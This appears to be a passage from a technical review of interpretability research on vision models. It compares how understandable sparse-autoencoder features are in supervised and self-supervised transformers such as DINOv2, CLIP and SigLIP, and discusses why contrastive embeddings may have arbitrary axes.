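|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 80% | 0.72 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 | 65% | 0.71 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 50% | 0.73 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 51% | 0.82 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 77% | 0.90 |
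| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 84% | 0.80 |

With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B still comes first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues say the broad order is preserved, but the correlation between the two rankings, 0.71, isn't statistically significant. Some loss was likely, because participants had learned each feature from RISE heatmaps. Still, the result suggests that the gap between ViT-B and the best self-supervised model is fragile, while the low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are more robust.

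The choice of dictionary seems to matter less. About half of the features from DINOv3 and CLIP had no match in the second dictionary, so those features may depend on how training happened to start. But restricting the comparison to stable features changes each model's score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stay ahead of the other four.

A poor dictionary could make a model look hard to interpret, so Colin and colleagues also compared how well each dictionary rebuilt its model's activations, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. The supervised models had the lowest $R^2$ but the highest interpretability scores, so poor reconstruction can't explain why the other models scored lower.

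However, the difference in reconstruction could have made the supervised models look more interpretable than they are. ViT-B's dictionary leaves out 28% of the variation and SigLIP's only 10%. If the parts that are hard to reconstruct are also hard to understand, ViT-B's dictionary may omit more of them. Nobody has tested this, but comparing dictionaries with equal reconstruction quality would be a good start.

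The main plausibility results held when Colin and colleagues recalculated the scores with six other models that match images to text. Both supervised models scored above the other four vision transformers every time, and SigLIP's features always scored lowest, even when SigLIP itself did the scoring. Using whole photographs instead of crops changed little. However, plausibility measures only whether a description fits the images. A wrong description such as "dog" could score well for a feature that responds to fur, because a dog would be visible in the crops.

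### Possible causes of the gap

CLIP and SigLIP learned from human-written text, yet both scored below ViT-B, so a lack of human supervision can't be the whole cause of the gap. Colin and colleagues conclude that the common factor is "foundation-style pretraining itself", by which they mean training on broad data for general use.

The comparison does not fully support this conclusion, since none of the four lower-scoring models learned from class labels either. They also differ from the supervised models in their training data. CLIP, for example, learned from about 300 times as many images as ImageNet's standard training set contains. Testing a self-supervised model trained only on ImageNet photographs, such as the original DINO, or a supervised model trained on hundreds of millions of images would help separate the effect of labels from that of the data.

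The test may favour models trained on ImageNet labels, because the dictionaries, the photographs and the probe that selected the features all came from ImageNet. The probe selects ViT-B features that training had already shaped to distinguish these classes. DINOv2 was not trained on those labels, so the probe selects whichever of its features happen to help, and these may be clearer on other kinds of image. Colin and colleagues list the bias from selecting features relevant to the probe's decisions among the limitations in the first version's checklist. Repeating the study with street scenes or randomly chosen features would show how much these choices affect the results.

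People might also do well by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature. The probe appears to have used the feature to help classify the photograph in each pointing trial, so the feature often responds to the object that gives the photograph its class. This shortcut would help more with models whose features cover the object than with those whose features respond to the background. Colin and colleagues measured the effect of elimination on the older forced-choice test by replacing the informative examples. They report no similar control for pointing, although one would be simple to run.

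The researchers suggest that the foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but which people can't easily make sense of. This is possible, but the study didn't test it. If such features were the main cause, the most capable models should generally be the hardest to understand. Yet DINOv3 was much more accurate on ImageNet than CLIP (83.9% against 78.2%) and had almost the same localizability. CLIP was also slightly less accurate than ViT-B (78.9%), so higher ImageNet accuracy can't explain why CLIP's features were harder to locate.

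Colin and colleagues consider DINOv3 an encouraging exception because its training explicitly promotes local features. It scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, and slightly higher on plausibility and agreement. The two models also differ in their training data and other details, so this comparison can't show that promoting local features caused the higher scores.

### Training a self-supervised model on human judgments

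*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the pointing task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the NIGHTS similarity judgments. The study also tested DINOv3, and analysed responses from 119 people.

| Model | Localizability | Agreement with people on NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
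| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on human judgments | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77.0% |

The fine-tuned model scored about as high as ViT-B did in the six-model study. It had learned from human judgments but not from class labels, so a model doesn't need class labels to score high on this test. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original gives stronger evidence about causes than the correlations do, because the two have the same architecture and initial training.

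The result is surprising because scores on NIGHTS, which measures fine-grained similarity, didn't predict interpretability across the six models. One reason may be that those models' scores differed by only about 4 points, which left little variation to correlate with interpretability. Another may be locality, since Colin and colleagues observed that the fine-tuned model's features fired in smaller regions and relied less on the surrounding scene. They judged this by looking at examples, not with the Hoyer measure.

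The fine-tuned model's features also looked less visually rich, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by 7 points. Colin and colleagues suggest greater locality could explain the drop in accuracy. If so, fine-tuning may have made the features easier to understand partly by removing information useful for classification. That would be a trade-off between capability and interpretability, at least for this way of changing the model.

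The fine-tuning study is also a reason for caution about small gaps in the six-model comparison. Its analysis accounted for differences between participants and between photographs, and the 7-point gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 wasn't significant. The tests reported in the six-model study treat responses as independent, although each participant gave many, so they probably overstate how certain the smaller differences are, including ViT-B's 6-point lead over DINOv3 and CLIP.

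### An automated comparison with mixed results

Chiaburu and colleagues compared dictionary features from a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP without relying mainly on people. In all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of sparse autoencoder, the supervised ViT had the highest monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other.

Their other score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations. They divided each image into a four-by-four grid and had an image-captioning model describe every square. A language model read the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activated the feature, then wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used this explanation to predict the activation for each square of ten other images from the squares' descriptions. The score is the correlation between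 the predicted and actual activations.

On this score, the supervised ViT came first in only one of the nine settings, while DINOv2 and SigLIP each came first in four. On the ImageNet subset, for example, DINOv2's best average was 0.43 and the ViT's was 0.42. The ViT's advantage therefore depends on how researchers measure interpretability.

This is weaker evidence than the human study. The captions leave out much of what is in an image, and a four-by-four grid is too coarse to isolate small details, so the score may miss the advantage of local features. Chiaburu and colleagues checked it against human responses for only two features and found a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. They also found no clear correlation between this score and the monosemanticity score across their settings, so a high monosemanticity score does not guarantee that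 a description of the feature will predict where it fires.

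## What dictionary features in self-supervised transformers respond to

Learning what a model's features respond to requires examining them one by one, because an average score on a pointing or prediction test doesn't reveal this. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary features and published the results in an interactive browser.

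The version of DINOv2 studied turns an image into 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, the class token and four register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image. The dictionary describes each token with about eight features and reproduces more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

To find out which features matter for a task, they used linear probes. A probe multiplies the activations $A$ by its weights $W^\top$. If $Z$ holds the feature activations and $D$ the features' directions, then $A \approx ZD$, and so

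$$AW^\top \approx Z\,(DW^\top)$$

The matrix $DW^\top$ gives the effect of each feature on each of the probe's outputs. For example, a feature that raises the "rabbit" score by 0.4 per unit of activation and has an average activation of 0.5 contributes 0.2 to that score on average.

Fel and colleagues compared three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling every pixel by object (segmentation) and estimating the distance to each point in the scene (depth). Classification used a larger share of the dictionary than the other two, probably in part because it has more outputs. Features stand out in this comparison because they help with a task, so they may not be typical of the thousands of others.

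### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features activates most strongly on photographs of the animal, but its activation map is bright on the surroundings and dark on the animal itself. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features.

In the rabbit photographs, the feature fires outside the rabbit but stops firing when the rabbit is removed. Someone who saw the photographs with their activation maps would probably misname it "grass" or "background". The researchers confirmed the dependence on the rabbit with RISE, the masking method described earlier. Using 8,000 masked copies for each explanation, they found that the rabbit was the region that mattered most.

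They interpret this as a learned negation, meaning that the patch is not the object but the object is present elsewhere in the image. This could help a classifier that averages over all patch tokens, since evidence for "rabbit" on a patch of grass counts as much as evidence on the rabbit. It could also help when something hides part of the animal. Both benefits are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. "Negation" may be too strong, because the masking results show only that the feature depends on the animal. That could simply mean that attention spreads information about the animal to the patches around it.

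Elsewhere features show that an activation map can mislead. In the earlier example of the lizard on a pebbly road, the map suggested that the feature responded to pebbles. The synthetic image Ghiasi and colleagues made for that feature also looked like gravel, so this interpretation is safer than it would be for an Elsewhere feature.

The choice of heatmap could reverse the result of a pointing test. Colin and colleagues scored clicks with RISE heatmaps, which would be bright on the rabbit, so a participant who clicked on the rabbit would score well. The same click would score badly on an activation map.

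### Borders and depth cues

The 50 most important features for segmentation all fire along the outlines of objects. Some respond most strongly to the edges of animal ears, others to the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. If a feature's top-activating photographs show animals with a thin bright line around the ears, a viewer would probably call it an ear detector, especially after seeing only small crops. But if the feature responds to the outline, it should be much weaker on a close-up of the inside of an ear. The name "ear" is partly right, since the features differ in which edges they respond to most strongly, but it omits their shared response to outlines. People usually find features that fire in a small area easier to understand, but a border feature's small bright area could still suggest the wrong name.

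Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the activations of the 100 features most important for depth changed. Most of the alterations blurred or filtered the image, and one warped its geometry. The features fell into three main families.

| Family | What its features respond to | Alterations that affect it most |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Lines that converge in the distance | Warping, and filtering out everything except fine detail |
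| Shadow | Cast shadows and gradual changes in lighting | Median filtering, which suppresses shadows |
| Changes in detail | Transitions between sharp and smooth regions | Blurring and median filtering |

The top-activating images for a perspective feature contain strong converging lines. Such photographs often show streets, corridors or railway tracks, so a viewer might name the feature after one of these. Warping the image is a good check because it bends the lines but leaves the tracks recognisable. A feature for changes in detail might similarly be mistaken for a flower detector if its top images showed sharp flowers against blurred backgrounds.

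The families overlap, since many of the features respond to several of the alterations. DINOv2 developed these features without receiving any depth measurements. Network Dissection would probably miss them because its list of concepts leaves them out. The study didn't examine a supervised model, so it doesn't show that such features are more common in self-supervised models.

### Features of the whole image

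Fel and colleagues also checked which tokens each feature fires on, regardless of task. Hundreds of features fire only on the register tokens. They respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as motion blur, lighting, lens distortion or artistic style. Only one feature fires exclusively on the class token, and it does so for every image.

The top-activating images for a motion-blur feature might show cyclists, cars and running dogs. A viewer looking for a common object would find none and might conclude that the feature was polysemantic. A pointing test couldn't measure how well people understand this feature, because the feature has no location in the image. Colin and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on patch tokens, so their study didn't include such features.

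Three other features fire on every image in the dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Their top-activating photographs might have no subject in common, but their activation maps would make the pattern obvious.

### Patch tokens that stop describing their patch

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues explain why some models have register tokens. They found that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2 were vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens tended to appear where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Linear probes recovered a patch's position and pixels less accurately from these tokens than from ordinary ones, but recovered the class of the whole image more accurately.

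Some patch tokens have very large norms, probably because the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. Registers give it another place to store that information. In models trained with a few registers, the large-norm patch tokens disappeared.

These artefacts can mislead anyone who interprets a feature by where it fires, since a bright spot on an empty patch of sky may have nothing to do with the sky. The artefacts can also distort a dictionary. If 2% of token vectors are ten times as long as the others, they account for about two thirds of the total squared length ($0.02 \times 100 = 2$, against 0.98 for the rest). An autoencoder that minimises squared error may then use much of its dictionary to reconstruct them, unless researchers first rescale the tokens.

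The artefacts aren't specific to self-supervised models. Darcet and colleagues also found them in DeiT-III, trained on class labels, and OpenCLIP, trained on captions, but not in the original DINO. The artefacts could make a particular model harder to interpret, but they can't explain a general difference between self-supervised and supervised models.

Long training can cause a separate problem. Siméoni and colleagues found that as they trained large DINO-style models for longer, classification kept improving but segmentation eventually got worse. The patch tokens were becoming more similar to the class token and losing local detail. Registers kept the tokens' norms stable but didn't prevent this.

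DINOv3 counters the problem with a method called Gram anchoring. It uses an earlier copy of the model, from a time when the patch tokens still had good local detail. If the rows of $X_S$ are the current model's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ are the earlier copy's, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the cosine similarity between two patches in the same image. If a rabbit patch and a grass patch had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier copy and now have a similarity of 0.7, the loss pushes the similarity back towards 0.2. The loss restricts only these similarities, so the tokens themselves can keep changing.

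Gram anchoring may be one reason people could locate DINOv3's features more easily than DINOv2's. A good test would be to train the same model with and without Gram anchoring and compare the two versions.

### Human ratings of neurons and features in each layer

*Into the Rabbit Hull* concentrates on features that stood out, such as for their usefulness in a task or the tokens they fire on. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a broader picture, because its raters judged randomly chosen neurons and features. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. For each layer, they mixed 640 visualisations of neurons and dictionary features and rated each as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people from outside the field also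 gave ratings.

Both groups rated dictionary features well above neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. Features in the middle layers often responded to things that take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. The perspective features in DINOv2 are similar, since they respond consistently to something few people would think to name.

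The early layers seemed uninterpretable until the visualisations showed which patch activated a feature most. For example, one feature responds to L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a single patch, so it would look inconsistent if the visualisations showed only whole photographs.

These ratings measure whether people think they see a meaning, not whether they could predict a feature's response. This matters for DINOv2, because participants in Colin and colleagues' study were confident about its features but scored relatively poorly on them. The study also tested only one late layer of each model, so its scores may not apply to the middle layers.

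The study also measured how much of each model's behaviour a small set of neurons or features could explain. The researchers selected those most important to a photograph's class, replaced the rest with their typical values, and checked how much of the class score remained. The table gives the results of their best selection method on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over sets of neurons or features of different sizes.

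| Model | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

A small set of neurons explains much less in DINOv2 and CLIP than in the supervised ViT, but dictionary features narrow the gap considerably. These results fit the suggestion that models trained without class labels spread information over more units, which would make them look particularly hard to interpret one neuron at a time. However, the test may favour the supervised ViT because it was trained to produce class scores.

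### Abstract concepts in CLIP neurons

Some CLIP neurons respond to a different kind of abstract concept. Ghiasi and colleagues named one neuron's concept "morbidity" because its synthetic image resembles skulls and tombstones, and its top-activating photographs include skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. Another neuron responds to disco balls, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer, which they group under "music". Others seem to respond to a view from above, many copies of the same object, or images placed side by side, as in a before-and-after comparison.

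Skeletons and bloody weapons look different, but captions may describe them in similar ways. A feature that responds to both could therefore be useful to CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, unlike DINOv2. The register features that Fel and colleagues found are also abstract, but they concern how a photograph looks rather than what people associate with its contents.

This contrast is suggestive, but the evidence for it is thin. Ghiasi and colleagues compared CLIP with label-trained classifiers and didn't examine a self-supervised model, so they can't rule out a "morbidity" neuron in DINOv2. They also show only a few chosen examples, and the names may be wrong. The images in the first example would fit "Halloween" or "horror films" just as well, and with those names we'd expect a different response to a photograph of flowers at a funeral.

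### Unstable dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two quite different dictionaries, as the six-model study found for DINOv3. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Archetypal SAE*, and the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 features uses it. Each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one, whereas an ordinary autoencoder can use any direction. For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues grouped the activations into 128,000 clusters and used the cluster centres as the points to average. The constraint keeps the features close to activations the model produces and makes the results more consistent between runs. Consistency alone doesn't show that the features are correct, though, because a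 method could make the same mistake every time.

### Tests against human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionary features with attributes that people had already labelled, such as "striped breast" in photographs of birds, or objects in everyday scenes. It measures how well a feature matches an attribute with the F1 score, which combines the proportion of the feature's activations that are correct with the proportion of photographs showing the attribute that activate the feature. For example, if 100 photographs show a striped breast, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on 60 other photographs, the two proportions are 50% and 60%, and the F1 score is 0.55.

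The researchers also matched attributes with groups of up to three features, because one attribute may be divided between several. To allow for accidental matches, they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder, a score that rises with the size of the dictionary.

A match could still come from things that occur together. In one example, a feature that matched "sports ball" had four top-activating photographs that were all related to tennis, but not all of them contained a visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a plain or spotted breast, or a street with or without a car. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to an attribute that was added, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change for one that was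 removed, the score is

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each feature is counted only as on or off, so a perfect set would score 2 by switching on for every addition and off for every removal. The maximum is 1 for the scenes, where objects were removed but never added.

For DINOv2, single features matched the bird attributes poorly at every dictionary size, and groups of features did clearly better, so many of these attributes don't correspond to one feature. Larger dictionaries weren't reliably better. With TopK, a common type of sparse autoencoder, the match with bird attributes improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images was highest at 256 to 512 and then fell. This decline was milder for DINOv2 than for CLIP. Matryoshka, another type, scored highest on edited images with the largest dictionaries.

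The bird dictionaries were trained on only a few thousand photographs, and some of the larger ones seem to have overfitted, so these results aren't enough to conclude that a dictionary of 32,000 features is too large. Klotz and colleagues also used only the class token, so their results don't cover border features or anything else that depends on patch tokens.

They also tested the measures that other researchers use, and found that with CLIP, the average monosemanticity score changed little when they replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations. This weakens one of the results in favour of supervised training, because the supervised ViT's consistent lead in Chiaburu and colleagues' automated comparison was on a monosemanticity score.

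### Tests of the linear representation hypothesis

Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its usual form holds that each token is a sum of a few features whose directions are nearly at right angles. Chiaburu and colleagues examined whether dictionaries that fit this description are also easy to interpret. The table shows their results for DINOv2 on part of ImageNet. Coherence measures how similar the dictionary's directions are, so the hypothesis predicts a low value. The last column is their score for how well a language model can predict a feature's activations.

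| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.0059 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.0026 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.0010 | 0.43 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the activations well, but the predictability of their features varies by a factor of five. The matching-pursuit dictionary has the highest predictability but the lowest monosemanticity. Whether DINOv2's features are judged hard to interpret may therefore depend heavily on the autoencoder as well as the measure. A check with the standard autoencoder on bird photographs showed that the predictability scores aren't just noise, because the score fell from 0.35 to about zero when the researchers shuffled the image descriptions.

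None of the dictionaries has the combination of sparsity and low coherence that the hypothesis predicts. The standard dictionary has the lowest coherence, but it is hardly sparse, since half of its features are active at once. Its coherence is identical to four decimal places on all three datasets, which suggests that training may have left some of its directions near their random starting values. The matching-pursuit dictionary is very sparse but contains nearly identical directions.

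The dictionary of 32,000 features doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. Fel and colleagues found that its directions were more similar to each other than random directions would be. Some pairs of features with opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. These results count against a simple version of the hypothesis but don't refute it, because an autoencoder may fail to find a structure that is in the model.

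### Alternatives to directions

Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2's concepts are better described as points and regions than as directions. Their argument starts from how attention works. Each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention step) gives a token a weighted average of value vectors, with positive weights that add up to one. The result must lie in the region between those vectors. The transformer then adds up the outputs of all the heads, each after a linear map:

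$$y = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\, v_{h,i}, \qquad \alpha_{h,i} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{h,i} = 1$$

Here $v_{h,i}$ is value vector $i$ of head $h$ after that map, and $\alpha_{h,i}$ is its weight. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives a Minkowski sum, so the researchers call their idea the Minkowski representation hypothesis. On this view, a token might be close to "rabbit" among animals and to "brown" among colours, and its vector would be the sum of the two.

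For example, in a layer with two units, "rabbit" could be the point (2, 0), "fox" (0, 2), "brown" (1, 1) and "white" (−1, 1). The direction from the origin to "rabbit" is (1, 0), so a token's score along it is its first coordinate.

| Token | Sum of the two points | Score along the "rabbit" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Brown rabbit | (3, 1) | 3 |
| White rabbit | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Brown fox | (1, 3) | 1 |
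| White fox | (−1, 3) | −1 |

A white rabbit and a brown fox get the same score, but the top-activating images would all show brown rabbits, so a viewer might reasonably name the feature "brown rabbit" or just "rabbit". Representing concepts as points also limits how far an activation can meaningfully increase, since no mixture of these animals and colours scores above 3. Pushing a token further along the direction creates something the model never produces itself.

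The researchers support this with three observations. Straight lines between two real tokens quickly leave the region where tokens occur, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay inside it. Mixtures of only ten points per image reconstruct that image's tokens better than a sparse autoencoder does. These points also tend to be active in groups, as they would if they formed separate sets, such as one for animals and one for colours.

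Fel and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, and it has gaps. Fitting a single image with ten points chosen for it is easier than fitting all images with one dictionary. The argument from attention leaves out the feed-forward parts of the transformer, which also change the tokens. The argument also applies to any vision transformer, so even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't explain why self-supervised models in particular would be harder to interpret.

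Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, object to activations for a different reason. A layer may contain information that later layers ignore, and a dictionary of its activations would include it. They propose using centroids, which summarise how a part of the network responds to small changes in its input. If $J$ is the matrix of these responses for a given image, the centroid is $J^\top \mathbf{1}$, the sum of the rows of $J$.

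Walker and colleagues trained autoencoders on both activations and centroids from DINOv2 and DINOv3, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Many of the activation features in DINOv2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to their closest match in DINOv3, while the centroid features matched better. They conclude that the poorly matched features are spurious. But the coordinates of two separately trained models need not correspond, so a feature that both models share could point in a different direction in each. More convincingly, linear probes on the centroid features classified new photographs more accurately than probes on the activation features.

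Under the Minkowski hypothesis, no method that examines only one layer's activations can determine which points the model combined to form each token. In the rabbit example, adding (1, 0) to both animals and subtracting it from both colours changes all four points but none of the four tokens, so both versions give the same activations. Fel and colleagues prove that this problem is general and suggest also looking at attention weights and earlier layers, which show how the model put each token together.

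## Why the axes of a self-supervised representation may carry no meaning

Visualising single units makes sense only if a layer's coordinate axes are special in some way. One reason to doubt this for contrastive models is that rotating all of a model's embeddings together replaces each coordinate with a mixture of the old ones without changing the training loss.

### Rotating the embeddings

If a loss depends only on the inner products or distances between embeddings, and nothing else constrains the embeddings, then rotating an optimal solution gives another optimal solution. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem.

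The proof takes one line. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, and let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. Then

$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x')) = f(x)^\top R^\top R\, f(x') = f(x)^\top f(x')$$

The rotation preserves every inner product, so it also preserves the loss. Setting $x' = x$ shows that it preserves the embeddings' lengths too, so the theorem covers losses based on cosines, like those of SimCLR and MoCo. SimCLR can produce the rotated embeddings without changing its architecture, because its projector ends in a linear layer whose weights can be multiplied by $R$.

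Two images are enough to show the consequences.

| | Embedding of image A | Embedding of image B | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |

Before the rotation, each axis responds to one image. Afterwards, each axis responds equally strongly to both, though the first axis is positive for A and negative for B. If A shows a fox and B shows a teapot, the two images tie for the highest activation on the second axis. That axis looks polysemantic, even though the embeddings separate the images as well as before.

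*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) concludes that the individual coordinates of such embeddings carry no intrinsic meaning, and that only quantities unaffected by rotation are well defined. This is correct for the loss, which stays the same when the embeddings are rotated, but training also depends on the architecture, starting weights and optimiser, which could favour some rotations over others.

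There is some evidence that the axes do carry meaning. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) scored models from 0 to 100 on how far each coordinate carries information about only one property of an image. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in properties such as size and position, BYOL scored 31.3, SimSiam 26.5 and MoCo 4.2. BYOL and SimSiam pass one view's embedding $z$ through a small predictor network $q$ and compare the result with the other view's embedding. Like MoCo's loss, their losses allow the embeddings to be rotated by any rotation $R$, since replacing $q(z)$ with $Rq(R^\top z)$ compensates for it. The freedom to rotate therefore doesn't determine how mixed the coordinates end up. On the four other datasets, though, BYOL and MoCo scored within three points of each other, so BYOL's advantage may be limited to very simple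 images.

### Requiring non-negative outputs

Wang and colleagues prevent these rotations by applying a ReLU to the projector's output, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This rules out the turned embedding (−0.71, 0.71), and any other rotation of the original pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) also makes at least one number negative. The only change that preserves the inner product and keeps every number non-negative is swapping the two axes, which doesn't mix them.

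This works because the two embeddings lie on the axes. The pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) could turn by more than 30 degrees in either direction without any number becoming negative. A guarantee therefore needs assumptions about the data. Wang and colleagues prove one for a variant of the contrastive loss called the spectral loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

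Here $x^+$ is another view of the same photograph and $x^-$ is an independently drawn view. They assume that every image belongs to one or more hidden, or latent, classes. Two views of a photograph must behave like independent draws from the same latent class, and every latent class must have at least one image that belongs to no other. The model must also have as many outputs as there are latent classes. Under these conditions, the best non-negative solution is unique apart from the order of its outputs. The output for class $c$ is

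$$\phi_c(x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

With two equally common classes, an image that certainly belongs to the first gets (1.41, 0), and an image equally likely to belong to either gets (0.71, 0.71).

The proof uses the fact that any two exact solutions differ only by an orthogonal matrix $T$, meaning a rotation or reflection. Take an image that belongs only to class $c$. Its embedding has one non-zero entry, so multiplying it by $T$ gives a positive multiple of one row of $T$. The result has to be non-negative, so that row can't contain a negative number. The same argument applies to every class, so no row of $T$ contains a negative number. The rows are also at right angles to each other, which is possible without negative numbers only if no two rows are non-zero in the same column. Each row then has a single non-zero entry, so $T$ only reorders the outputs.

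This property is called identifiability, and it is weaker than interpretability. The latent classes depend on how training alters the photographs, and people might not recognise them. Wang and colleagues' framework even allows every photograph to be its own latent class, in which case a separate output for each photograph would be perfectly identifiable but explain nothing.

The second assumption is also only approximately true in their data. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, about 70% of images activated fewer than 20 outputs, but none activated fewer than two. They also tested the theory by using images with the same class label as matching pairs, which should make the number of latent classes ten. The non-negative model's activity then fell mostly on ten outputs, as the theory predicts, while the activity of a model trained with ordinary contrastive learning was spread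 over many more.

### What non-negativity changes in practice

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on a ResNet-18 backbone with and without a final ReLU, which makes the outputs non-negative. For each output, they measured class consistency, the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. The non-negative version was clearly more consistent, though they show the results only as a chart. The CIFAR-10 images that most strongly activated an ordinary output often mixed classes such as deer and aeroplanes, while those for a non-negative output mostly came from one class.

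About 90% of the non-negative outputs were zero for any given image, compared with almost none of the ordinary outputs. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, but that would account for only about half of the outputs if they were spread evenly around zero. The percentage also depends on the loss. A CIFAR-10 model trained with the spectral loss had 69.65% zeros, while an $\ell_1$ penalty, a common way to encourage sparsity, produced 0.03%. This comparison is biased towards the ReLU, because only values below 0.00001 were counted as zero, and a penalty tends to leave many values small but not exactly zero.

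Their feature-selection experiment gives better evidence about the axes. They trained both versions on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and kept only 512 of the projector's 2,048 outputs. They then trained a linear probe on these 512 outputs and, separately, used them to retrieve images of the same class. They scored retrieval by mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Outputs kept | Probe accuracy, ordinary | Probe accuracy, non-negative | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, non-negative |
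|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 512 with the highest average activation | 66.5% | 68.9% | 10.2 | 14.2 |

In the ordinary model, a random quarter of the outputs does almost as well as the full set, and choosing them carefully barely helps. We would expect this if the model's axes were arbitrary, since every output would then carry a similar mixture of information. In the non-negative model, the choice of outputs matters a great deal.

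The benefit doesn't extend to every output. Another measure estimates how much information about the image an output has that the others don't. For the best 100 outputs, the non-negative model averaged 3.87 and the ordinary one 0.69, but over all outputs the averages were 0.48 and 0.47. Some non-negative outputs are also zero for every image, including 86 of 512 in one model.

The change slightly improved the accuracy of linear probes on the backbone, from 87.6% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10, from 58.6% to 59.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 68.7% to 69.4% on ImageNet-100. SimCLR therefore doesn't need mixed outputs to perform as well as it ordinarily does, at least at this scale.

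These tests involved no human participants. Class consistency, like Network Dissection, does not count consistent responses to something that has no label. Wang and colleagues also measured interpretability only at the projector's output, not in the backbone.

### Rotating the axes of a trained network

Network Dissection counts the units that match a labelled concept, so it can be used to test how much the choice of axes matters. Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The number of unique concept detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If most directions in the layer were about as interpretable as its units, the count should have stayed roughly the same.

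Rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. To check that a network can also learn from rotated activations, Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of another scene-trained AlexNet and retrained all the layers above them. Accuracy was 51.7% with a random rotation between the frozen and retrained layers and 51.9% without one. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate even when one has far fewer units that match a concept.

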